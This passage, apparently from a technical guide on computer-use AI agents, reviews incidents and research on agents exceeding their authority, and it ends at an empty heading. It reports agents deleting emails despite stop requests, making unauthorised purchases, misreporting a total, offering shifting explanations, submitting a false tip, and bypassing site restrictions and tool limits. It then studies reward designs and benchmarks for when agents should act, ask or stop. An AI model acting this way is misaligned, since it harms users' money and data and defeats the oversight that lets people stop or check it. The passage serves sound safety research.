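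The explanation is plausible but unproven. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue saying that she had removed the "be proactive" instructions she could find beforehand and might have missed one. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the agent later told her that it remembered the rule and had violated it. That reply is weak evidence against the explanation, because her question had just reminded the agent of the rule, which it may not have had available earlier. The extent of the loss is also uncertain. Yue described the agent racing through her inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

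Yue then told the agent three times in three minutes to stop, but it carried on. Compaction can't easily explain this either, because her messages were too recent to have been lost in a summary. She couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer. A stop request should therefore go to the program that runs the agent, which can block further commands whatever the model does. If the request is just another message in the conversation, the user depends on the model to notice and obey it.

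#### Operator's eggs

OpenAI's Operator used a browser by moving a cursor, which makes this case the closest to the invoice example. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist, asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. It needed his logins for grocery services to see delivery prices, and those accounts had his credit cards saved. He writes in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) that Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, encountered a $20 minimum order, and switched to another site. A few minutes later, his phone showed a purchase. The eggs cost $13.19, and fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43.

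Operator then reported a total of $19.68, which was wrong, probably because the checkout page obscured some of the fees. The hidden fees don't explain the purchase, because Fowler had asked for a search and hadn't authorized an order at any price. He had told Operator earlier that it could add more eggs to a basket to check the final price, and it may have read that too broadly, though nothing in his account confirms this.

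Operator could have stated the full price and asked Fowler to confirm the purchase. It was capable of working out a full price. In another of his tasks, it misread a $13 saving on his internet bill as a price of $13, then gave the right total, with taxes and fees, once he asked for it. OpenAI's rules already required confirmation before a purchase. OpenAI said that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards and that the company was examining why the agent occasionally failed to ask.

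#### The 72 eggs

In November 2026 Matt Smith, an investor, received 72 eggs he hadn't asked for. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, reports his exchange with his agent afterward. The agent wrote that it had put four cartons of 18 "in the cart you checked out" and could find no note explaining why. It then suggested that it had misread a line in a photo of his shopping list. When Smith replied that the list had no line for eggs, the agent said it must have added them for no reason.

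The explanation changed as soon as Smith challenged it, so nobody can tell from this what was hidden or what the agent assumed. It is clearer that the agent skipped a check. Comparing the cart with the list would have exposed four cartons of eggs that weren't on it. If the agent's remark about the checkout is accurate, Smith could have caught the mistake himself but approved the order without reading it. The agent also kept no notes. If it had recorded the source of each item as it added it, such as "line 4 of the list", it would have had no source to record for the eggs.

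#### Anthropic's tests on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers several incidents. In some, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In others, it exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal.

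Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a site about unsolved murders, it submitted a tip saying that it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the Philadelphia police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. In a separate case, Claude submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

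A form on a practice site looks much the same as one that an agency will act on. Claude apparently treated a live form as part of an exercise, although it could have checked the site's address. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) gives a similar account, in which 20 incomplete visa applications reached the State Department after practice environments failed to load. The account comes from a small news site, so it deserves some caution. If it is right, the agents couldn't do the task as set and should have reported that the practice site was down.

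Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task as given. Of the five incidents, this one gives the most direct evidence that failing to stop is a tendency of the model and not just a gap in someone's set-up. Anthropic says it is changing Claude's training to reduce this tendency. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also fixed the barrier's most obvious weakness by removing live web access from its internal evaluations.

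### How often agents exceed their authority

Incidents reach the news because they are striking, so they can't show how often agents go beyond their instructions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this under controlled conditions in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, a study led from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon. They collected 44 real cases and expanded them into 286 tasks in areas such as travel, finance and office work.

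Each task has a written contract that states the user's instruction, what counts as finishing, and which actions the user has not authorised. In one task, the agent may consult a programming forum to diagnose an error but may not post there in the user's name. An agent can always finish its task without exceeding its authority, but the test environment does not block unauthorised actions. A simulated user replies only if the agent contacts it. After the run, another model compares the record with the contract. A human reviewer agreed with that model's judgements about authority in 97 of 100 sampled runs.

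Four models, each tested at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent programs, exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Across combinations of model, effort and program, the rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's agent program.

| Comparison | Runs that exceeded authority |
|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% or 19.1% |
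| Overstepping would cause direct harm, or would not | 17.9% or 20.8% |
| Malicious instructions planted in the task, or ordinary pressures | 17.6% or 23.5% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing, or did not | 14.0% or 21.6% |

The difference between harmful and harmless overstepping could be due to chance, but the difference between planted instructions and ordinary pressures probably isn't. These pressures include a vague instruction, a tempting item next to the one the user asked about, and so much material that the agent loses track of an early limit, which Yue thinks happened in her case. A defence against attackers wouldn't remove any of these pressures.

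Even among runs that completed the task, 19.1% exceeded the agent's authority. In another run, Gemini 3.8 Flash kept going when it should have stopped. The user had asked it to find a target figure in its workspace. It listed the computer's running processes, searched folders outside the workspace and read a private finance file, until it reached the step limit without finishing.

Agents that consulted the user overstepped less often, even after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the agent program, the reasoning effort and the kind of task. This association may not be causal, because runs in which an agent asks may differ in other ways. For instance, the task may have made the boundary easier to notice. The simulated user also refused every unauthorised action that an agent proposed, whereas a real user may approve without reading.

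The paper overstates its findings when it says that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorised. The researchers built every task around a pressure to overstep, so the rate in everyday use could be much lower. However, the test counts only the unauthorised actions that each contract lists, so it misses any others. The runs lasted about five minutes at most, and the agents worked through tools and files instead of a browser. The study therefore supports the claim that current models often treat being able to do something as permission to do it, but it doesn't establish a failure rate for an agent that pays invoices on a screen.

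### Was the agent at fault, or its surroundings?

One objection is that these agents had too much access and too few safeguards against mistakes. Crane blamed Railway more than Cursor, and Computing reports that many readers of his post thought the user was just as much to blame. An earlier case supports the objection. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer had a database that wouldn't start because two volumes were attached in the same place. In *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), the customer describes deleting one of them with the same command and then discovering that it held the live data. Railway's staff replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The lack of a delay before deletion was therefore dangerous whether a person or an agent sent the command.

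The comparison is limited because that customer had a reason to delete a volume and picked the wrong one, whereas Crane hadn't asked for any deletion. The surroundings explain why the agent's mistake was so damaging, but not why it decided to delete anything, and a developer has to deal with both. If an agent attempts a wrongful deletion in one task out of 100, and a barrier independently misses one attempt in 20, damage follows in one task out of 2,000, and lowering either rate makes it rarer.

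Narrower access is the better remedy where possible, because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. It would have prevented the deletions at PocketOS and in Yue's inbox. Computer-use agents are harder to restrict. A website usually gives a customer one login for both reading and paying, so Operator couldn't look up Fowler's delivery price without also getting access to his saved cards. Fowler could have removed the cards first. Otherwise, the program around the agent has to recognise the purchase button and hold the click until the user approves. Operator already had a confirmation rule but did not follow it.

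Backups have an even narrower use. They can restore a database, and perhaps a deleted email. But when an action reaches another person or company, the only reliable protection is one that works before the agent acts. A backup can't withdraw a tip submitted to a police website, and restoring the accounts would not return a payment to Northwind's customer.

The five cases also differ in what they support and how strongly. The PocketOS case is good evidence for delaying deletions and limiting what access tokens can do, because Railway confirms how the command worked, but it is poor evidence about the agent's reasoning. The Operator purchase shows that a confirmation rule can fail in ordinary use, although that agent is almost two years old and newer ones may ask more reliably. The case of the 72 eggs is evidence for little more than having the agent keep notes and read the cart.

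### Who pays for a wrong purchase

In the United States, users will often have to pay for an agent's mistaken purchases. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-verification company Nametag, says in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* that banks consider users responsible for purchases by an agent they have authorised to act. The article names American Express as the only card provider that currently offers protection against an agent's mistaken purchases. It advises giving agents read-only access where possible, or a separate account with a limited balance. Nametag has an interest in stricter checks, and Painter is describing general practice, not a legal ruling.

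Disputing the charge can be hard even when the user is right. In an example from Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), a user tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders it anyway. The shop has a valid order from the user's account, the payment service has a valid charge, and the company behind the agent has the instruction not to buy. All three records are accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction. The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents acting for a user to keep real-time records of what they do, but it would not expressly require those records to be linked across the companies involved.

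Developers can keep better evidence before a law requires it. Before the agent clicks Pay, its program can save the user's original instruction, the exact question the user approved, and a screenshot of the supplier, amount and card. If the agent pays the wrong Northwind invoice, those records will at least show whether the user approved that payment.

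## Training an agent to find out before it acts

A developer can train an agent to make these choices instead of relying on prompts and checklists. Much of this training uses *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts each task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A computer-use agent usually scores 1 for completing the task and 0 for anything else. Training on this score makes the agent more skilled, but it also encourages guessing, because a wrong guess scores the same as stopping.

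### Why completion rewards teach guessing

Suppose the agent can't tell which Northwind invoice the user means, its best guess is right 60% of the time, and nobody is available to answer a question. If a correct payment scores 1 and a wrong payment or a stop scores 0, guessing scores 0.6 on average. Even if the guess were right only 1% of the time, guessing would still score higher on average than stopping. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) similarly proves that on question-answering tests where only right answers score, declining to answer is never the best choice, whatever the model believes.

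Now suppose a wrong payment loses λ points. Guessing earns 0.6 − 0.4λ, so stopping becomes better once λ exceeds 1.5. For a guess that is right with probability p, the two options are equal when

λ = p/(1 − p).

This is the earlier threshold for acting instead of stopping, with the right payment worth 1 point. With the earlier Northwind values, λ is 9.

Many of the studies below train the agent with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt's score with the average score for attempts at the same task. Suppose the agent makes six attempts: three pay the right invoice, two pay the wrong one and one stops. The table shows each attempt's score minus the group's average. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did in attempts with positive values and less likely to repeat what it did in those with negative values.

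| Penalty for a wrong payment | Right payment | Wrong payment | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 | +1.0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 9 | +3.5 | −6.5 | +2.5 |

Without a penalty, training discourages stopping exactly as much as paying the wrong supplier. A penalty of 9 makes training encourage stopping instead, and the five guesses then average −0.5.

*OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a completion reward to train a web agent on live websites. The agent's average success rate on three benchmarks rose from 52.0% after learning from examples to 68.4% after reinforcement learning. But none of its 13 browser tools lets it ask the user a question, and every unsuccessful attempt scores zero, apart from a penalty for badly formatted output. Training also discards any task on which all attempts get the same score. This would include tasks the agent should stop because no attempt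 can succeed.

According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), a fixed penalty trains the model for only one confidence threshold, but an agent needs a much higher threshold for a payment than for a draft. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* suggests stating the threshold and the matching penalty in each question's instructions. The agent must also know how likely it is to be right. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), completion rewards often make a model's confidence less accurate because they don't penalise lucky guesses. The paper proposes having the model state its confidence and lowering the reward by the squared error in that confidence. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence then loses 0.81 points, compared with 0.36 at 60%. Both remedies come from work on question answering, which doesn't show how well they work for actions on a screen.

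Any reward also depends on a judge that can tell whether the agent succeeded. When Yang and colleagues used a weaker judge, the agent's training scores rose, but its success on the test websites was much lower. Hidden state makes judging harder because, as *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) notes, screenshots may not show the decisive evidence, such as a changed file or setting. In *VeriCUA: Learning Proactive Verification for Reliable GUI Agent Rewards*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to look for such evidence in the software itself and to decide when it has checked enough. When this judge, which is separate from Sun and colleagues' VeriCUA, supplied the reward, the trained agent's success rate rose by 3.21 percentage points.

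### CIGAsk: rewarding a question for its answer

When a user is available, rewarding an agent for completing the task can teach it to ask, because the answer makes success more likely. But an agent that rarely asks has few chances to learn this. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) therefore rewards the question itself. Its method, CIGAsk, trains a model to answer requests such as "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" about a table with figures for both 2018 and 2019.

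The reward has three parts. One is the accuracy of the final answer, measured by how many words it shares with the correct one. Another depends on how much the user's reply helped:

0.3 × [ln P(correct answer | reply) − ln P(correct answer | no reply)].

If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the reward for the question is about 0.42. The probabilities come from a copy of the model that stays fixed during training. When the researchers used the model being trained instead, overall accuracy fell from 0.795 to 0.607, perhaps because the standard for a good question kept changing.

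The last part teaches the model when to ask. The model gains 0.3 if it asks at least once about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 if it doesn't. On a clear request, it loses 0.3 for asking and gains nothing for answering directly. This requires training data with each request already labelled as clear or ambiguous.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,087 requests, with GPT-4o playing the user. The table shows results on 1,952 test requests.

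| Method | Accuracy (0 to 1) | Asks on ambiguous requests | Asks on clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that lets the model choose | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Imitation of example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Answer and usefulness of the reply | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Answer and when to ask | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three rewards (CIGAsk) | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

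When the model was rewarded only for its answer, it asked about fewer than one in ten ambiguous requests, even though a user was available to reply. The reward for when to ask had the largest effect on how often it asked, and the reward for useful replies improved the answers that followed.

CIGAsk still asked too often. Only 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so if the test set has the same mix, about six in ten of the requests it queried were clear. This over-asking may depend on the underlying model, since Gemma-2-9B, trained in the same way, asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones. The researchers ran each version once, so small differences may be due to chance.

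### Rewarding information gain in tool-calling tasks

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) apply a similar reward to the customer-service tasks of τ-bench. They leave the agent unchanged and train a separate small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to ask the user questions. After each tool call, this model either asks a question or decides that none is needed.

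Its reward works like PROUR's. The more the reply to a question helps predict the user's true goal, the higher the reward for asking it. Not asking gets zero reward.

The researchers trained the model on data from 500 shop conversations and tested it on 115 other shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. Across five agents, the average success rate rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% when the model asked 1.2 questions per task. Qwen3-8B, a larger model without this training, asked 2.6 questions per task, and the success rate was 23.0%.

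They also tried rewarding the agent based on a language model's grade for each question, though a question can seem sensible to the grader without helping the agent. With this reward, Qwen3-8B scored 18.3% on the shop tasks, the same as with information gain, but only 8.0% on the airline tasks, compared with 17.3% with information gain.

Better questions could not have raised that agent's success rate much further. It completed 15.4% of tasks from the vague instructions, 17.8% with the trained questions, and only 18% when it had the user's full intentions from the start, so most of its failures must have had causes other than vague instructions.

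### CLEAT: comparing asking with not asking

A user's answer can tell an agent something about the user without helping it decide what to do. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the user needs to arrive helps the agent choose between them, but asking which airline the user prefers doesn't.

CLEAT measures usefulness by trying both options:

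1. It takes a point in a conversation and runs the rest of the task several times, letting the agent continue as it likes.
2. It returns to the same point, asks a particular question, and runs the rest several times again. The user's goal is the same in every run.
3. The question's value is the average score with it minus the average score without it.
4. A small model, the *controller*, learns to predict this value from the conversation. The agent learns from the same runs, which score above or below the average for continuing without the question.

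When the agent continues as it likes, it may still ask questions of its own, so the measured value is what this particular question adds. That value changes as the agent improves, so CLEAT collects new runs in every round of training. After training, the controller has the agent ask the question with the highest predicted value, if that value is above zero.

Suppose CLEAT tries the question "Which invoice?" where the agent would otherwise guess. The right payment scores 1 point, and each question deducts 0.2 points (2 minutes, if the right payment is worth 10 minutes). In four runs without the question, the agent pays the right invoice three times and the wrong one once. In four runs with it, the agent always pays the right one. If the wrong payment scores −9, the average is −1.5 without the question and 0.8 with it, so the question is worth 2.3 points. If the wrong payment scores zero, the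 average without the question rises to 0.75, and the question is worth only 0.05. CLEAT can therefore value questions sensibly only if the task's score reflects the harm of a mistake.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with CLEAT and with several other methods. The table shows success rates on a travel-planning task and three kinds of customer service, and how often the model correctly judged whether an instruction was too vague.

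| Training | Travel | Airline | Shop | Telecom | Judging vagueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 23.8% | 20.9% | 20.0% | 65.7% |
| Imitation | 50.5% | 25.8% | 26.8% | 21.8% | 77.5% |
| Task score only (GRPO) | 42.3% | 24.3% | 27.5% | 24.2% | 66.1% |
| Information gain | 43.8% | 25.0% | 18.0% | 22.1% | 66.7% |
| CLEAT | 63.7% | 35.0% | 32.5% | 24.9% | 84.0% |

CLEAT had the highest average in all ten settings the researchers tested, but some of its leads are small. Its lead over GRPO on telecom tasks is well within the variation between runs. On the shop tasks, training with the information-gain reward, which follows Deng and colleagues, did worse than no training. Deng and colleagues' own shop results were slightly positive, but they used other models and an earlier version of the benchmark, so both findings may be right.

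The agent kept some of what it had learned when the controller was removed, and still succeeded 59.5% of the time on the travel tasks when it chose its own questions. But on requests with missing information, it obtained every missing detail only 34.9% of the time and gave the right answer 48.4% of the time, so scoring only the final answer must have counted some lucky guesses as successes.

### How question rewards go wrong

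A model can earn a reward for getting informative replies from a simulated user without learning to ask good questions. If the user responds to "Can you tell me more?" by revealing everything, that question works for every task. Deng and colleagues report that their model tends to exploit an over-helpful user in this way, so they trained it with one that reveals a detail only in reply to a specific, relevant question.

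CIGAsk's simulated user is instructed never to reveal the answer, to address only the point the agent asked about, and to keep its reply under 20 words. If the agent asks for "more details", the user replies, "What specifically do you need?"

The simulated user must also be competent. When Qwen2.5-3B played the user, CIGAsk's accuracy fell from 0.795 to 0.677. On eight ambiguous requests checked, the 3B model's replies matched the intended meaning only once, so good questions often led to misleading answers. Qwen2.5-7B's replies matched all eight times, and CIGAsk was nearly as accurate with it as with GPT-4o playing the user.

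If the simulated user is so strict that it answers only one point per message, the agent has little reason to combine its questions. A real user would probably prefer a single message about the invoice and the payment reference. The simulated user should therefore answer every specific point in a message and refuse only vague requests.

Agents also often ask about requests that are already clear. A reward for information gives them no reason to consider the user's time. Developers can include clear requests in the training data and subtract points for each question, as CIGAsk's penalty does. The results above suggest that a 0.3-point penalty was too small for one of the models. A larger penalty may not help, because raising both the bonus and the penalty to 0.5 made CIGAsk ask less often about ambiguous requests as well as clear ones.

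The opposite problem is an agent that never asks. Every attempt then earns zero from a reward for replies, so the agent can't learn from that reward. To prevent this, CIGAsk penalises the agent for not asking when a request is ambiguous, while CLEAT inserts questions itself so that the agent experiences what happens after one. Developers can also start by training the agent on examples of good questions, although CIGAsk's starting model never asked when trained by imitation alone.

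The researchers tested all three methods on text conversations or named tools. In those settings, the user's request and the tool's output reach the model as text, and the software doesn't change while the model generates a response. None of the results shows that an agent working from screenshots would learn to scroll before asking the user, or would recognise that a click will make a payment.

### Learning to explore a screen

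*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) studies whether reinforcement learning teaches an agent to find its way around an interface. Its simulated app is a tree of screens linked by icons. The icons are uncommon and have random names, so the agent can't rely on prior knowledge of real apps. Each screen also has "home" and "back" icons. A typical task is "From page_0 to page_6".

The researchers compared three ways of training Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In imitation, the model learned from recorded routes. In single-step reinforcement learning, it chose one action at a time on a recorded route and was rewarded for correct clicks. In multi-step reinforcement learning, it moved through the app freely and received a reward of 1 for reaching the target screen and 0 otherwise.

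| Training | Reaches the target in one attempt | In at least one of five attempts | Targets seven steps away, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 14.3% | 20.9% | 1.3% |
| Single-step reinforcement learning | 17.2% | 22.3% | 3.4% |
| Multi-step reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 25.2% | 8.3% |

Free exploration helped most on distant targets. In one run, the agent took a wrong turn at its fourth click, tried other routes, went back and eventually reached the right screen. An agent trained only on perfect routes would have seen few examples of recovering from a wrong turn.

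The skill didn't carry over well to unfamiliar icons. When the researchers replaced the icon images, the multi-step agent's accuracy on longer routes in recorded tests fell from 52.4% to 7.5%. Evidence from real software is also limited. After further training on examples from real apps, the multi-step agent completed 15.5% of AndroidWorld's tasks and the imitation agent 12.9%, a difference of about three tasks out of 116.

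This kind of exploration is safe only because every action in the simulated app can be undone. A wrong click never lowers the final score as long as the agent reaches its target in time. On an accounts page, the same reward would encourage the agent to click Pay to find out what it does. A better practice app would include buttons that send, delete or buy, with a large penalty for pressing the wrong one and no "back" icon to undo it.

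### Learning to check, ask and hand over on a screen

Some recent work trains screen-based agents to check their actions or involve the user. *Don't Act Blindly* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriGUI, a phone agent that predicts how each action will change the screen. At the next step, it compares the new screenshot with that prediction and states whether the action worked.

To create examples of failure, the researchers took a screenshot from before an action and paired it with a history claiming that the agent had already acted. The agent had to notice that nothing had changed and choose a corrected action. During reinforcement learning, it gained 1 point for judging the previous action correctly, lost 0.5 for reporting a failure when the action had worked, and lost 2 for reporting success when it had not. If q is the probability that the action worked, reporting success is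 better when

q − 2(1 − q) > (1 − q) − 0.5q,

which means q must be above two thirds. The unequal penalties thus teach the agent to want good evidence before it reports success.

The researchers tested recovery by showing agents an unchanged screen after a supposed action. The table shows how often the 3-billion-parameter model chose the right way to recover.

| Training so far | Recovers correctly |
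|---|---|
| None | 35.0% |
| Imitation of successful steps only | 29.7% |
| Imitation of 70% successes and 30% failures | 45.5% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 51.1% |

Training only on successes made recovery worse. When failures made up 10% of the training data, recovery barely improved, at 30.3%. A 50% share gave no further gain and made ordinary steps less accurate. The trained model also did better on AndroidWorld, where no failures were planted, completing 12.6% of tasks compared with 6.1% for the original model.

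However, VeriGUI treats an unchanged screen as proof that the action failed. This is usually right for opening an app but dangerous for the Northwind payment, where the form can look the same after a successful payment. An agent trained to correct and repeat its last action could pay twice. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a different limitation, which is that the method misses failures that change the screen. Training for commit actions should include successful actions that leave the screen unchanged and teach the agent to check the payment history.

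Other developers use examples to teach agents to involve the user. *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) describes tasks that leave out critical information on purpose. When the agent reaches a step that requires this information, it asks a simulated user who has it and may answer, correct the agent or refuse. These conversations become examples for the agent to imitate.

*BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), from the phone maker vivo, describes a phone agent with two separate actions for involving the user. The agent uses *clarify* to ask about a gap in the instruction, then continues after the answer. It uses *call_user* to stop at a critical screen, such as a payment or deletion, and hand over control with the information the user needs to decide. It learns when to use each action from checked examples, before reinforcement learning on hundreds of real phones. The agent scored 84.9% on AndroidWorld,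 but that benchmark measures completed tasks, not whether the agent asks or hands over at the right time.

One of vivo's methods for reusing failed runs may discard useful examples of stopping. In the report's example, the user wants to buy the cheaper of two headphone offers. The agent compares the prices but can't check out because the account has no payment method. The method cuts off the failed checkout and rewrites the instruction to request only the comparison, which turns the run into a success. A developer could also keep the original instruction and add a correct ending in which the agent reports the price and says it bought nothing because the account has no payment method.

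VeriOS trains an agent to ask, and the estimator is trained to estimate hidden state. Both also use screens or records of screen actions, but each teaches only part of the decision. None of these studies tests an agent trained with a score that reflects the harm of each mistake to choose between acting, looking, asking and stopping.

### A training set for the Northwind payment

A developer could build such a training set from closely matched cases. In the basic case, the agent has scrolled through the whole list and found only one invoice that fits "March". It has confirmed that the card belongs to the company, and the user's standing approval covers the payment. The other cases differ from this one only as the table describes.

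| Change from the basic case | Right next step |
|---|---|
| None | Act: pay the invoice |
| The agent hasn't reached the end of the list | Look: scroll down |
| The list has a second invoice, dated 24 February and due on 26 March | Ask which invoice the user means |
| The standing approval expired yesterday | Ask for permission to pay |
| There are two possible invoices, and the user doesn't reply before the session ends | Stop, leaving a draft |
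| The agent has clicked Pay, and the form has reloaded unchanged | Look: check the payment history |
| The agent has clicked Pay, and repeated checks of the history show no payment | Stop, and report that the result is unknown |

The right step must depend only on what the agent has seen, because it can't respond to facts that are still hidden. If it hasn't reached the end of a list of invoices, it should scroll whether or not there is a second invoice further down. The training set therefore needs both versions of that case, one with a second invoice and one without.

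The scores are the earlier Northwind values. The right payment earns 1 point, a wrong or repeated payment loses 9, a question loses 0.2, a look loses 0.05, and stopping earns 0. An agent that stops when it should have paid therefore misses 1 point. An unauthorised payment should count as a failure in training even if it goes to the right supplier, and the program around the agent should still block such payments when the agent is in use.

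Whether an agent learns to scroll depends on the mix of training cases as well as the scores. Suppose a share h of unfinished lists hide a second matching invoice, and an agent that pays without scrolling picks the right invoice in half of those cases. Paying at once scores 1 − 5h on average. Scrolling first, and asking if there are two invoices, scores 0.95 − 0.2h, which is better once h exceeds about 1%. If a wrong payment scored zero instead of −9, h would have to exceed about 17%, so an agent trained mostly on lists without a hidden second invoice would learn not to scroll.

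The developer should vary the suppliers, dates, page layouts and wording across the set. Otherwise, the agent might learn to ask whenever it sees the name Northwind. The simulated user should sometimes answer clearly and sometimes say they don't know, refuse permission or never reply, because an agent that always gets an answer in training has no reason to learn to stop.

Training could begin with examples of all four choices, so that the agent tries each of them, and then move on to reinforcement learning. The accounts software should be a test copy that the developer can restore to a saved state. The developer could then use CLEAT's method to run the task from the same point with and without a question, or with and without a scroll. The judge should read the test system's payment records as well as the final screenshot, because a screenshot may not show that the agent paid twice.

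Developers can also turn these cases into paired tests if they keep some suppliers and applications out of training. Until such tests exist, it is only a reasonable guess that methods developed on text conversations will work on a payment screen.

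## Testing whether the agent chooses well

Agents trained on completion scores learn to guess, and the same scores don't show whether an agent guessed during a test. For example, a benchmark that includes the Northwind payment might award 1 point if the agent pays the invoice the user meant, even by guessing, and 0 otherwise.

| What the agent does | Score |
|---|---|
| Scrolls, finds both invoices, asks, and pays the right one | 1 |
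| Pays the only invoice it can see, which happens to be the right one | 1 |
| Asks, gets no reply, saves a draft and stops | 0 |
| Pays the wrong invoice | 0 |

The score doesn't distinguish a careful agent from a lucky one, or a harmless stop from an irreversible mistake. BLIND-ACT, by contrast, gives full marks to an agent that refuses everything. A good test should include cases where the agent should act and cases where it shouldn't, and record what the agent checked before deciding.

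### OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld, which Xie and colleagues released in 2024, gives credit for one kind of stop. Of its 369 tasks, 30 are impossible, and the agent scores on those only by declaring that it can't do the task. An agent that gave up on every task would therefore score about 8%. Giving up on a possible task scores zero, as does deleting the wrong file.

OSWorld has no user to ask, so an agent with an ambiguous instruction has to guess what the scoring program checks for. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, rewrote the instructions to state the success criteria. GPT-5's average success rate rose from 57.6% to 68.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 70.2% to 73.1%. So some of the original failures came from reasonable readings that the scoring program didn't accept, and some of the successes were probably lucky guesses.

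These models are no longer the best. The openJiuwen system described earlier completed 93.5% of the tasks in OSWorld's corrected edition, which leaves little room to tell strong agents apart.

XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 much longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Its designers removed any task that remained impossible or ambiguous after review, so stopping is never the complete answer. For missing information, they added a simulated user who reveals certain facts about the task if the agent asks. In one task, the agent has to apply for a visa document but lacks some of the financial evidence. Weaker agents submitted the incomplete application instead of asking for the missing evidence.

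Only six of the tasks are labeled as involving the user, too few to measure precisely whether an agent asks well. Hidden state is much more common. In 43 tasks the agent has to infer something that the instruction doesn't state, and in ten the facts change while it works. For example, a chat message overrides a purchasing rule after the agent has started filling in the orders.

OSWorld 2.0 checks the final state of each task against an average of 27 checkpoints. Claude Opus 4.8's screenshot results, given earlier, were the highest in June 2026, with 20.6% of tasks fully completed and 54.8% partial credit. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 72.6% for the new model and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are probably partial-credit scores, since otherwise full completion would have more than tripled in three months.

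Partial credit measures progress better than a single pass or fail, but the agent can still earn it by guessing, and it doesn't show how the agent reached its result. In a separate audit of 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks. One agent saw that the disk had 398 MB free, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, and filled the disk.

### AgentAbstain: the same task with and without a reason to stop

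Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks for *AGENTABSTAIN* to test whether an agent can tell when to act and when not to. In one version of each task, the agent has what it needs and should act. The other version changes one thing in the instruction, the data or the tools, so that the agent should refuse or ask.

The pairs cover eight reasons to hold back. The last column of the table shows the average result across the 17 models, where a pair counts only if the model handled both versions correctly.

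| Reason to hold back | When the agent can notice | Example | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | Before starting | "Send the patient's record", without saying which patient | 51% |
| Ambiguous action | Before starting | "Clean up my Gmail", which could mean archive or delete | 39% |
| Conflicting requirements | Before starting | A user who is travelling to Paris on 20 April wants a flight leaving Paris that day | 33% |
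| High stakes | Before starting | Post the user's salary details to a company chat channel | 36% |
| Inadequate tools | Before starting | Convert a file when the tools can't write the new format | 67% |
| Failed tool | While working | A tool that the task depends on always returns an error | 56% |
| Conflicting evidence | While working | The user says a meeting is at 2 pm, but the calendar says 3 pm | 28% |
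| Emerging risk | While working | A tool result reveals a danger that the request didn't mention | 55% |

Agents did best when a tool was missing or broken and worst when two sources disagreed. Such disagreements are especially relevant to computer-use agents, which often have to choose between a screenshot and the page structure, or between a list and a payment history.

Three people reviewed 100 of the pairs, and each rated at least 94 as well designed. A few boundaries are still debatable. Someone could arrive in Paris and leave the same day, although the request is more likely a slip. A user who asks the agent to post their own salary has also clearly said what they want.

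#### How the scoring works

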